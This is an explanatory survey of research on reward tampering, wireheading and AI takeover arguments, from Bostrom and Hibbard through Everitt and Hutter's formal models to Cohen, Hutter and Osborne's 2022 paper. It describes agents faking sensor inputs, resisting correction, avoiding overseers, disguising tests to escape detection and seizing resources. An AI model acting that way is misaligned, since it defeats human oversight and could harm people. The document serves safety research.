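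Goertzel is right that a catastrophe can be possible without being probable, and *Superintelligence* gives no probability for the reward case. But the dog comparison does not fit a reward maximizer, which can follow the arithmetic of step 4 without an instinct for survival. To rebut the argument for such an agent, he would have to dispute its assumptions about the downsides, the discount or the agent's abilities, but he mostly disputes whether advanced AIs will be reward maximizers.

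The book contains an answer to his hope that an AI would pick up values from people. Bostrom writes that people do acquire new values this way, but that many kinds of agents would have reason to prevent changes to their final goals. Goertzel thinks systems that keep a fixed utility function would lose out to systems free to change. He describes OpenCog, his own open-source project, as guided but not rigorously driven by its formal goals.

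The disagreement is therefore about step 1. Bostrom's reply holds if a system chooses whatever best serves a fixed goal, and replacing reward with another goal then does not remove the pressure to expand. The reply is no longer convincing if the system's goals shift as it learns, though people then have less basis for predicting what it will want. Goertzel proposed studying the treacherous turn in experiments on AIs below human level. Bostrom objects to relying on tests because a sufficiently capable AI would behave well during them, but this is less of a problem with systems too weak to plan such a deception.

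### Control through persuasion

In Bostrom's scenario the agent takes over by physical means, whereas Hibbard expected a takeover that would be harder to notice. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, which he first circulated in 2014, Hibbard (2015) writes that AI would defeat people with brains, not brawn, and that they might not even know AI was the source of their troubles.

His main example is a fictional company called Omniscience, which supplies everybody with an electronic companion. The companions connect to a central AI that learns who influences whom and how ideas spread. The chief executive cannot understand this model of society, so he tells the AI to maximize profits. The AI might then start a popular movement against regulating AI, encourage people to become addicted to their companions and deflect blame for any harm. People who had grown fond of their companions would be reluctant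 to suspect them.

The AI in this story maximizes profit, but an AI rewarded by human users would have similar reasons to influence them. The example illustrates steps 4 and 5, with the agent's power coming from understanding people. Hibbard argues for this ability by comparing future systems with the self-driving car of 2014. Engineers mostly designed the car's model of the world, so they could build in rules such as waiting for cyclists. He says future systems will learn models too complex for any person to follow, so their designers will not be able to add safeguards in the same way. In the story, the AI uses its knowledge to defeat regulation, but Hibbard gives no calculation to show that it would do so.

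Hibbard's mathematics is related to AIXI's, but he restricts it to finite sets, which he considers adequate for a finite universe. Muehlhauser and Hibbard had also said that their results about wireheading do not depend on infinite computation. This removes one objection to drawing lessons from AIXI, although a finite agent could still need far more computing power than anyone will ever have.

Hibbard's book distinguishes two ways an agent can go wrong at step 3. In "self-delusion", the agent interferes with its own observations. Hibbard's remedy is the model-based utility function he proposed in 2012. In "corrupting the reward generator", the agent manipulates whatever produces the evaluation, which may be people. An accurate model of the world does not prevent this, because the manipulated people really do give high scores.

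For that problem he proposes a utility function with three arguments, which evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another time. For example, a household robot might be able either to clean well, which its owner would rate at 0.7, or to alter the owner's brain so that he rates a filthy house at 1. The owner, as he is now, would rate that second future at 0. The robot alters him if it uses the altered owner's rating, but cleans if it uses the present owner's ratings of both futures.

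This addresses the mistake Hibbard had found in his own 2001 proposal, under which an AI would have made people easier to satisfy. But people also change their values for good reasons, and a robot that always consulted the owner as he originally was would ignore what he had learned since. Hibbard discusses how an AI might adapt as humanity's values evolve, but somebody still has to decide which changes count as growth and which as corruption. The robot also needs an accurate account of the owner's present values. Hibbard wanted it to learn these statistically because he thought no set of rules could describe them adequately.

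### The reward signal as evidence

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, discussed the reward signal in *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagines a much more capable version of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go. This version is rewarded for winning and knows only the board. If it became intelligent enough to work out that somebody outside the board was supplying its rewards, it might learn to communicate through patterns of stones and persuade its programmers to reward it all the time.

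The story illustrates steps 2 and 3, including how an agent with very narrow outputs might begin to influence people. Russell does not estimate how likely a Go program would be to form such a hypothesis. He worries more about an AI that people train with their own feedback. He concludes that, because it maximizes its reward signal, it would find a way to control them and force them to give it maximal rewards, which is step 4. He traces the problem to the assumption that rewards come from outside the environment, where the agent cannot affect them.

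He proposes solving this by distinguishing the reward signal from the actual reward. The agent should maximize the actual reward, which it cannot observe directly, and treat the signal as information about it. Tampering with the signal does not increase the actual reward, and it destroys information that the agent could have used.

For example, a robot might have ten days to clean with either soap or vinegar. One method has an actual value of 1 per day to its owner and the other has none, and the robot gives each an even chance of being the right one. If it leaves the signal alone, it can try soap on the first day, learn from the owner's score which method is right, and use that method for the other nine days, for an expected total value of 9.5. If it fixes the score at 1, it learns nothing and can expect a value of only 5. A robot that maximized actual value would therefore leave the signal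 alone, while one that maximized the signal would fix the score and collect a total score of 10.

If the robot already knew what its owner wanted, neither an accurate signal nor a false one would be of any further use to it. Step 3 therefore fails as long as the robot understands that a score it has produced itself is not evidence of a clean floor. As with Dewey's value learner, the designer has to specify how the evidence relates to the thing people care about. An agent may not be able to work out from rewards alone whether it should care about the floor or the score. This ambiguity became central to the 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne.

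In Russell's broader design, which does not rely on a reward button, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It begins uncertain about what they are and learns about them mainly from what people do. This changes the calculation in step 4, because a person who reaches for the off switch is giving the machine information about those preferences.

Suppose a robot thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying it out without asking is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets an owner who knows which is true decide, the result is worth 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, for an average of 6, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working. That reason weakens if the owner often makes mistakes, and it disappears once the robot is certain that the plan is good.

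Bostrom and Hibbard had also looked for goals safer than maximizing a signal. Russell's account adds a reason for the agent to keep the signal accurate and let people intervene, whereas Bostrom's tokens depend on keeping the keys out of the agent's reach. But this reason applies only to a machine that has the objective Russell describes. Training a system with rewards and calling them evidence does not ensure that the system treats them as evidence.

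## Formal models of corrupted and tampered reward, 2016 to 2021

Tom Everitt and Hutter, working at the Australian National University, had already given a mathematical form to Russell's idea of treating the reward signal as evidence when *Human Compatible* appeared. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) starts with a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They write that a moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will modify its sensors to get the maximum reward. In his 2005 book, Hutter had compared such tampering to taking hard drugs and expected AIXI to resist it. From 2016, he and his collaborators assumed that agents would have an incentive to tamper and looked for conditions under which they would not.

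### Reward as evidence about utility

In the 2016 model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state *s* of the world. A principal, who may be a person or a program, then issues an inner reward equal to the true utility of *s*. The agent sees only an observed reward *r*, which is the inner reward as reported by a sensor that the agent may have altered. An unaltered sensor reports the inner reward exactly, while a sensor fixed at 1 reports 1 in every state, like a delusion box that covers only the reward.

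The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, *B*, predicts the reward it will observe in each state, including the effects of a modified sensor. The second, *C*, gives a weight to each candidate utility function *u*, and so predicts the reward that an honest sensor would show. The agent uses the observed reward to update the weights, and it values an action *a* at

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

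Without a further restriction, an agent that learns its values from rewards in this way behaves exactly like one that maximizes reward, even though it seems to care about utility instead. After observing *r* in state *s*, the agent keeps only the candidate utility functions for which *u*(*s*) equals *r*. The last sum is therefore always *r*, and the whole expression equals the expected reward.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with two chess positions, one neutral and one lost. The agent initially gives a weight of 2/3 to the correct utility function, which scores the positions 0 and −1, and 1/3 to a mistaken one, which scores them 0 and 1, as if the aim were to lose. The agent can lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. A reward of 1 in a lost position is inconsistent with the correct function, so the agent would treat it as evidence that losing was the goal, move all the weight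 to the mistaken function, and value the plan at 1. The neutral position is worth only 0, so the agent prefers to lose.

The remedy is to let the agent consider only actions after which *B* and *C* predict the same rewards with the same probabilities. Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails this test, because *B* makes a reward of 1 certain and *C* gives it a probability of 1/3. For the actions that pass, the expected change in every candidate's weight is zero, and the value becomes

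$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{u}C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the calculation, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. The lost position is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position. The agent can still learn from the reward it observes.

The main attraction of the method is that the designer does not have to list every way of tampering with a sensor, though the designer must supply a *C* that agrees with *B* whenever the sensor is accurate. A small simulation had ten candidate utility functions and 20 states, each a combination of one of five situations and one of four sensor settings. The agent could recover *C* from two states in which the designers knew the sensor was accurate. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose the setting that showed the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent chose only among actions that passed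 the test, and under most settings all of these left the sensor alone.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences as an open problem. It also rules out only the agent's motive to tamper with its sensor. The agent might still damage the sensor by accident, or somebody else might tamper with it. A sensor stuck at 0 would pass the test in the neutral position, because both candidates predict 0 there.

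### True reward and observed reward

Wireheading is only one way a reward signal can go wrong. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. Without interfering with the score, it earned about 20% more points than a winning strategy, even though it lost every race.

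*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) put such errors and wireheading into the same model. Everitt and Krakovna's co-authors included Hutter, Orseau and Shane Legg, who had taken part in the 2003 mailing-list discussion. In the model, each state has a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and a corruption function turns it into the observed reward. In the boat race, the two rewards agree on most routes, but in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is 0. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the world from the start.

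Their first result is that no agent can do well if any reward might be corrupt. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, in which a state's true reward is 1 minus its true reward in the first. The corruption also differs, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and must behave identically. If it collects a true reward of 70 over 100 steps in one world, it collects 30 in the other. Any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest possible regret. One of the paper's examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The robot cannot rule out that the shower's reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt.

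Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, letting the agent reach any state and stay there, and assuming that many states have a high true reward. An agent that maximizes observed reward could still fail almost completely, and so could one that maximizes expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence of it, as Russell later recommended. With *n* states that might be corrupt, both can have a regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step, or 0.9 with ten states. The second agent settles on the state whose observed reward looks like the best evidence of a high true reward. If that state is corrupt, going back to it only produces the same false evidence.

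The robot that chose between soap and vinegar in Russell's scheme avoided this problem because it knew that a score it had set itself was not evidence. Everitt and colleagues' result applies when the agent has to work out from the rewards alone which ones are accurate, and they accept that it does not apply when the agent knows exactly how observed and true reward are related.

One solution is to give the agent richer data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't use observations from other states to detect an inflated reward. For example, suppose a robot observes a reward of 0 for one room and 1 for another, and at most one of the rooms distorts what it perceives. If the robot can assess each room only from inside, the true rewards could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. If it can assess both rooms from either one and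 gets the same answers each time, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because a mistake would require both rooms to distort its perception.

More generally, if at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can assess from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* different states, since accurate reports then outnumber false ones. People could provide such data by carefully evaluating situations when the agent is back in the laboratory, or through stories, which can describe a state from anywhere. The result helps less with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Russell helped to develop, because the agent infers what people want from their actions, and these mostly reveal the value of states close to the present one. Everitt and colleagues constructed a case in which such an agent misperceives the human's actions in one state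 and stays there forever, although they think it may be less vulnerable than an ordinary reward maximizer.

### Choosing at random among good options

When richer data is not available, the agent can avoid pursuing the highest observed reward. Jessica Taylor had proposed "quantilizers", agents that choose at random among good options. In the simplest version in the 2017 paper, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If there are |*S*| states, at most *q* of them corrupt, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of them reach the threshold, its average true reward is at least

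$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)\,|S|}\right)$$

A higher threshold raises the first factor but leaves fewer honest states to choose from. The best balance between the two is δ = 1 − √(*q*/|*S*|). If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97, at least 32 states reach it, and the regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid. It had one corrupt tile, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9. The other tiles gave 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps and compared the quantilizers with Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much reward to expect from each action. Q-learning had an average observed reward of about 0.92 in all three settings. The table shows the average true rewards, and its last column gives what an agent would earn if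 it were equally likely to settle on each tile above the threshold.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizers did roughly as well as an even choice predicts. With one goal tile and the two higher thresholds, they did much worse, so they must have settled on the corrupt tile in most runs. Random choice improved the average result, but results varied widely between runs because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

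Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantilizer may be less likely to wirehead, because overriding a sensor probably takes a rare and deliberate sequence of actions. This helps only if the threshold is low enough. If the cleaning robot can earn at most 0.6 per step by cleaning and 1 by holding its button, a threshold of 0.8 allows only options that involve holding the button. A threshold of 0.5 also allows cleaning, and the robot's chance of wireheading depends on how many of the allowed options involve the button.

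### Two kinds of tampering

The 2017 paper treats corruption as a fixed property of each state and leaves open what happens if the agent's actions can change the corruption. Everitt and Hutter (2018) addressed part of this question in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* by allowing the environment to modify the agent, so that an agent could indirectly change its own reward function. A year later they replaced that report with a paper written with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, which appeared in a journal in 2021.

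*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a number. An agent can tamper with it by rewriting its code or by influencing the feedback that people use to correct it. An agent can also tamper with the inputs. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. The boat in the lagoon did neither, since it only exploited a badly chosen reward function.

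The paper analyzes both with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Even when such a path exists, whether the agent has a reason depends on the probabilities and reward values.

The smallest useful diagram has one action *A*₁, the resulting state *S*₂, the reward function Θ₂ in force at that time, and the reward *R*₂. Two paths lead from the action to the reward:

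$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$$

The designers want the agent to take the first path, where it changes the world and the reward function scores the result. On the second, the agent changes the reward function itself.

The agent can instead choose *A*₁ by scoring the predicted state with Θ₁, the reward function it has when it chooses. An arrow from Θ₁ to *R*₂ replaces the arrow from Θ₂, so the second path no longer reaches the reward. The agent might be better off with a different Θ₁, but its action cannot change Θ₁, which was set before it acted. Everitt and colleagues call this design current-reward-function optimization and trace it to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine. Dewey's answer to Welch, that an agent judges every plan by its present utility function, relies on the same principle.

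A second action complicates the diagram, because the agent will choose it by the reward function it has by then. This creates a new path:

$$A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$$

Even if Θ₁ scores the final state, the agent now has a reason to control Θ₂, because Θ₂ determines what the agent will do next. The design removes the motive to inflate the reward but leaves the agent a motive to resist correction, as with the cleaning robot whose owner wanted to add a penalty for noise.

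Everitt and colleagues' second version also removes this path. The agent plans as if it would choose all its later actions by its current reward function, even though it will not. It therefore has no incentive to change the function or to prevent a change.

Their example is a grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended reward is 1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. By mistake, the reward function starts with these values reversed. If the agent passes the user's tile, the user corrects the values. The agent can also change either value itself by stepping on a special tile. With one diamond and two rocks, the three agents' best plans produce these results once carried out.

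| Agent | Best plan | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | Avoid the user, set both values to 1, gather everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, foresees changes | Avoid the user, gather the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores changes | Pass the user, then gather the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The middle agent never tampers with the special tiles, but it does worst by the user's standard because it protects a mistaken goal. The last agent gathers the diamond only because the user corrects it, and it would accept a harmful correction just as readily. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

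The results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's blog post about the work, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, reports an experiment on a similar grid, where the reward starts out correct and the agent can push a word to change what earns it. An ordinary learning agent soon discovered that pushing the word earned more reward. An agent that used the current reward function received less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. This second agent learned to gather rocks and diamonds as separate skills and used whichever one the reward function rewarded at the time, so it could still switch to rocks if it pushed the word by accident.

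### Faked inputs

Evaluating plans with the current reward function does not prevent an agent from tampering with its inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can attach pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It maximizes observed reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. The current reward function still rates this plan highly, because it is applied to the faked images. The distinction between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs explains how Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can solve the first problem but, as Ring and Orseau remarked, would still use the delusion box.

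To address this problem, Everitt and colleagues turn to Hibbard's proposal to base reward on what the agent believes about the world. The reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly. If one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor lists the possibilities in the opposite order, the same reward function would reward the opposite behavior. They again propose that the agent plan as if its current model would stay in use.

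A reward function could also examine the agent's complete history and give no reward once the agent has touched the fake diamonds. In this grid, it could reward only an agent that takes one step up, one step right and then stops. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who can specify that might as well program the steps directly. They conclude that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, their designs can be combined so that an agent of any ability has no motive for either kind of tampering, but someone still has to write a good reward function.

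### What happens when people resist

These models are more precise about steps 2 and 3 of the takeover argument than about step 4. In the 2016 model, the agent acts only once, and the principal has no chance to respond. In the 2017 model, nobody ever repairs a corrupt state. Its positive results also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and the learning strategies in the proofs visit every state. A real robot that followed such a strategy would at some point try disabling its owner to see what reward followed. In the model, this is only a temporary loss, because the robot can always return to its earlier state.

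The 2019 paper includes a user who corrects the agent, and two of its agents avoid that user, which is a simple form of step 4. They do not need force because the user is a tile that does not move. If the user could follow an agent around the grid, an agent that foresees changes to its reward function would have a reason to block or disable the user. The model does not determine whether the agent would succeed.

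The agent that ignores such changes has no motive to resist correction, but it can still conflict with people over the state of the world. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every step that a diamond lies in the goal area, with 100 steps left, and the user plans to take the diamond home after ten. The agent earns 10 if the user takes the diamond and 100 if it can keep the user out. The agent's reason to keep the user out runs along the path through *S*₂, which the designers left open on purpose. Everitt and colleagues left such side effects for later work.

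They also considered an agent that maximizes the intended reward and learns about it from the user. In the grid, it goes straight to the user to get this information. They warn that outside the grid, such an agent might forcefully interrogate people about their preferences.

On step 5, the 2019 paper tries to make the agent's ability irrelevant by removing its motive to tamper with its reward. The paper argues that isolating or encrypting the reward function probably won't work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses. It therefore does not estimate how capable an agent would have to be to overcome human resistance.

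*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which Hutter wrote with Michael Cohen and Badri Vellambi, calls the "reward hijacking" it expects of AIXI the correct behavior for a reward maximizer. Its conclusion adds that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power in the world to intervene in its own reward. This covers step 4 and is much stronger than the positions Hutter took in 2005 and 2012.

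The paper does not prove the statement about AIXI. It says that the search for power "follows straightforwardly from the directive to maximize reward" and cites Ring and Orseau, whose model has no people in it. It treats step 5 only as a condition, describing what an agent could do if it managed to take over the world. The paper's formal safety result concerns a different agent, which shares a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only the reward of the current episode. The episode ends when the operator leaves, so gaining power outside would come too late to help the agent.

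## The 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* claimed that AIXI would seek power. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) extended this claim to reinforcement learning in general. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) made a fuller argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, published in *AI Magazine* in August 2022. The argument rests on six numbered assumptions, so a critic can say which one is false.

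### A box that is never wrong

Earlier warnings were often about flaws in how an agent was evaluated. Dai worried in 2002 that an agent would find weaknesses in whatever evaluated its work, and the boat that circled in a lagoon was collecting points from a badly chosen score. The 2022 paper starts by removing this problem, supposing that a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the number, because nobody can give it a program that predicts the real world.

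Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explained the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He disliked the term "specification gaming" for this kind of failure because it suggests that designers could avoid the problem by thinking harder about what to reward. Designers could not choose a better reward than the number from a box that is always right, but that number still has to reach the agent through a physical system, which the agent may be able to interfere with.

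Other arguments start from a badly chosen objective, whereas the objective in the magic box example needs no fixing. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that human preferences are too complex to write down, so AIs pursue objectives that are slightly wrong. They argue that pursuing such a fixed objective tends to end in catastrophe once an AI is capable enough. They also note that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an AI scores well but produces undesirable results, are harmless, and that people can typically fix them by changing the objective.

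An alternative to the box is to tell the agent in words to make the world better. In response to this idea, Cohen said he had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence into a program that selects actions as its writer intended, though he did not call it impossible. Language models follow written instructions, but they learned to do so from examples and rewards, so one can still ask what goal they learned.

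### Two explanations of the same rewards

The agent's past rewards always matched both the number on the box and the number its camera saw. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, so it tracks the state of the world that people care about. The proximal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera sees, so it tracks the physical sending of the signal. "Distal" and "proximal" mean "far" and "near", measured from the agent's computation. Philosophers use the terms when they ask why a thought is about a distant object, such as a tree, and not about the light that reaches the eye. Cohen mentioned further candidates, such as the number that travels down a wire after the software has read it.

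| Situation | Distal prediction | Proximal prediction | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box shows 0.6 and the camera sees it | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The box shows 0.6, but a sheet of paper with a 1 on it covers the lens | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

More experience of the first kind does not help the agent choose between the hypotheses. If it starts out considering them equally likely, it still does after a million such steps, because both predicted every reward correctly.

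Cohen and Hutter described the experiment with the piece of paper in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary for general readers published in The Conversation. The agent makes the camera read a different number from the one on the box, remembers receiving the number the camera read, and rejects the distal hypothesis. An outside observer could have predicted this, since the agent's program treats whatever number the camera reads as reward.

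Cohen and colleagues state the general problem in terms of a message and what it refers to. People send a large reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them. No observation can refute this conclusion, because all the agent's evidence about reward comes through the signal. People want the agent to learn the distal hypothesis, that the reward reflects something about the world. Since observations can refute that hypothesis, it can at best fit the evidence as well as the other one.

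The cleaning robot in the first section learned the same thing when somebody accidentally leaned on its button. The agent with the camera could learn it from glare on the lens. The first four assumptions of the 2022 paper are meant to show that a capable agent would not need an accident to learn it.

### Why the agent would run a test

Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent will be at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about an unknown environment. This ensures that the agent will think of the proximal hypothesis. Cohen reasons in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* that if people can work out some possible answers to how rewards depend on actions, a very advanced agent will notice them too.

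Cohen accepts that an agent could earn high rewards on narrow tasks without considering where they come from, since fixed habits may be enough. For broader tasks, he gives the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game working out what earns points. The paper's example is an agent that talks to a depressed patient and could hardly do better than a human therapist without forming hypotheses about the causes of the depression.

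These examples show that a capable agent needs hypotheses about its task, but a player learning a game rarely thinks about the part of the computer that stores the score. Still, a person can think of it, and under assumption 1, the agent is at least as able to do so. Later critics took up a separate dispute about whether a system trained with rewards would pursue them.

Assumption 2 is that an advanced agent is likely to understand what it could gain and lose by learning, and to act rationally on that understanding. Such an agent has a reason to investigate. The Conversation traces reinforcement learning to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor should assign two untested treatments to a series of patients to cure the most. A doctor who always uses the treatment that did better on the first few patients may never discover that the other one works better. Trying both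 makes sense if enough patients are still to come. Cohen gave the example of an agent for which testing would be pointless, because it thinks one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards.

Cohen himself supplied a counterexample to assumption 2, a theoretical design for a pessimistic agent that avoids risky experiments. He still considers the assumption likely to hold, because he had to design this agent deliberately and expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan rationally. Ring and Orseau's agent, which stops exploring forever once it thinks exploring is too dangerous, is compatible with assumption 2 because it acts rationally on its beliefs. A rational agent will therefore run a test only if it expects to lose little reward by doing so.

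Assumption 3 is that the agent probably has no large built-in bias favoring the distal hypothesis over the proximal one. With such a bias, the agent could think of the proximal hypothesis but consider it too improbable to be worth testing.

Cohen says this assumption would fail for an agent that only plays chess, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is far simpler than a theory that includes planet Earth and a computer on it that decides who has won. By the same reasoning, Russell's Go program would be unlikely to infer that somebody outside the board was supplying its rewards. Cohen defends assumption 3 for agents that do useful work in the real world. These agents need a detailed model of cameras and computers anyway, so specifying that reward depends on one of them takes little extra information.

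One of the interviewers proposed creating the missing bias by covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these rewards were not real. Cohen pointed out that people would need a signal for this, such as a button, and that the data would then fit a revised proximal hypothesis, in which the reward is the number the camera records unless somebody has pressed the button. But this revision makes the proximal hypothesis more complicated and leaves the distal one unchanged. Enough such changes might make the agent ignore the proximal hypothesis altogether, and Cohen said he would be interested in research on this.

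Assumption 4 is that the agent would lose little reward by testing, according to both hypotheses. The agent does not yet know which hypothesis is true, so a test that would be ruinous under either one might not be worth the risk. The chess agent probably doesn't meet this assumption either, since it would have to influence the people watching through its choice of pawn moves. Cohen argues that a brilliant experimenter with many possible actions can usually find a test that loses little reward.

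People's reaction to the test is harder to dismiss. If they see the agent holding a sheet of paper in front of its own camera, they may switch it off, and the agent could lose far more than one step's reward.

A test also requires the agent to keep receiving rewards. Cohen noted that ChatGPT's developers had used rewards in training, but its users could not enter rewards during a conversation. He expects agents that stop receiving rewards after training to be of limited use in some settings, because they cannot learn what they should be trying to do in those settings.

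### What a test is worth

A hypothetical example shows how little evidence would justify a test. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.6 per step by behaving normally. It gives the two hypotheses even odds. A test takes one step and earns 0 if the distal hypothesis is true, after which the agent goes back to normal behavior. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the test earns 1, and the agent can keep the signal at 1 from then on. The expected total with a test is

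$$0.5\times 1000+0.5\times(0+999\times 0.6)=799.7$$

Without a test, the total is 600. If the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability *q* instead of one half, testing pays whenever

$$1000q+599.4(1-q)>600\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{0.6}{400.6}\approx 0.15\%$$

The threshold is low because the test risks 0.6 and could gain 400. It is far below the 71% that Ring and Orseau's inequality gives for an agent earning 0.6 per step, mainly because this agent can go back to work if the test fails. The example even overstates the risk. Covering a camera for a moment does not make the world worse, so under the distal hypothesis the agent should still expect a reward of 0.6 for that step. It would then lose no reward by testing, and any probability above zero would justify the test.

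The same calculation shows how strong a bias designers would need to prevent the one-step test. If the agent weighs hypotheses by length, as AIXI does, each extra bit in the proximal hypothesis halves its weight relative to the distal one.

| Steps left | Probability above which testing pays | Extra bits needed to prevent the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.015% | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015% | 20 |

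A bias that is large enough for a short assignment can therefore be too small for a long one.

The risk of detection changes the result more. If people might notice the test and switch the agent off, ending all reward, an agent that considers the hypotheses equally likely tests only when the chance of detection is below about 25%. This threshold hardly changes when more steps remain, because a longer future raises the possible loss as much as the possible gain. Watchful overseers could therefore deter a test that the agent would otherwise run despite its doubts. They could not deter an accident, and an agent might be able to disguise a deliberate test as one.

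The example also shows what the test adds to the danger. Suppose the agent cannot run a test and still considers the hypotheses equally likely. It has three plans to choose from, and the last would ruin the world by taking everything people need.

| Plan | Reward per step if proximal | Reward per step if distal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cover the lens with a 1 and keep working | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
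| Cover the lens and take people's resources | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent tampers with the camera even without a test, because doing so might help and has no downside. But it keeps working, since the number on the box may still determine its reward. If an experiment rules out the distal hypothesis, the agent loses its only reason to care about that number. The third plan is then as good as the second, and better if the extra resources protect the camera.

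### From the camera to the world's energy

In the University of Oxford article's example, an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile glues a photograph of a smiling person to the sensor. The photograph could still fall off or someone could remove it, so the agent might then eliminate anyone who could take it away. The article compares the agent to a heroin addict whose thinking is unimpaired. Hutter had also made a comparison with hard drugs in 2005, but had reached the opposite conclusion.

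The interviewers at Hear This Idea asked why the agent would not do something simpler, such as change the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, perhaps the next day. No hypothesis that fits the agent's experience would then predict nearly maximal long-term reward. The agent would need to change the cell and stop people from changing it back. This requirement links wireheading (step 3 of the argument) to takeover (step 4).

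Removing people would not be enough either, because a comet might hit the camera. Cohen imagined an agent that could raise its chance of getting maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If failure meant losing everything, the improvement would be worth 9 × 10⁻⁷ of a million years, or nearly eleven months of maximal reward, so the agent would accept months without reward to get it. People feel it is wasteful to use a lot of energy for such a small gain, but Cohen said it was unclear how to build that feeling into an agent.

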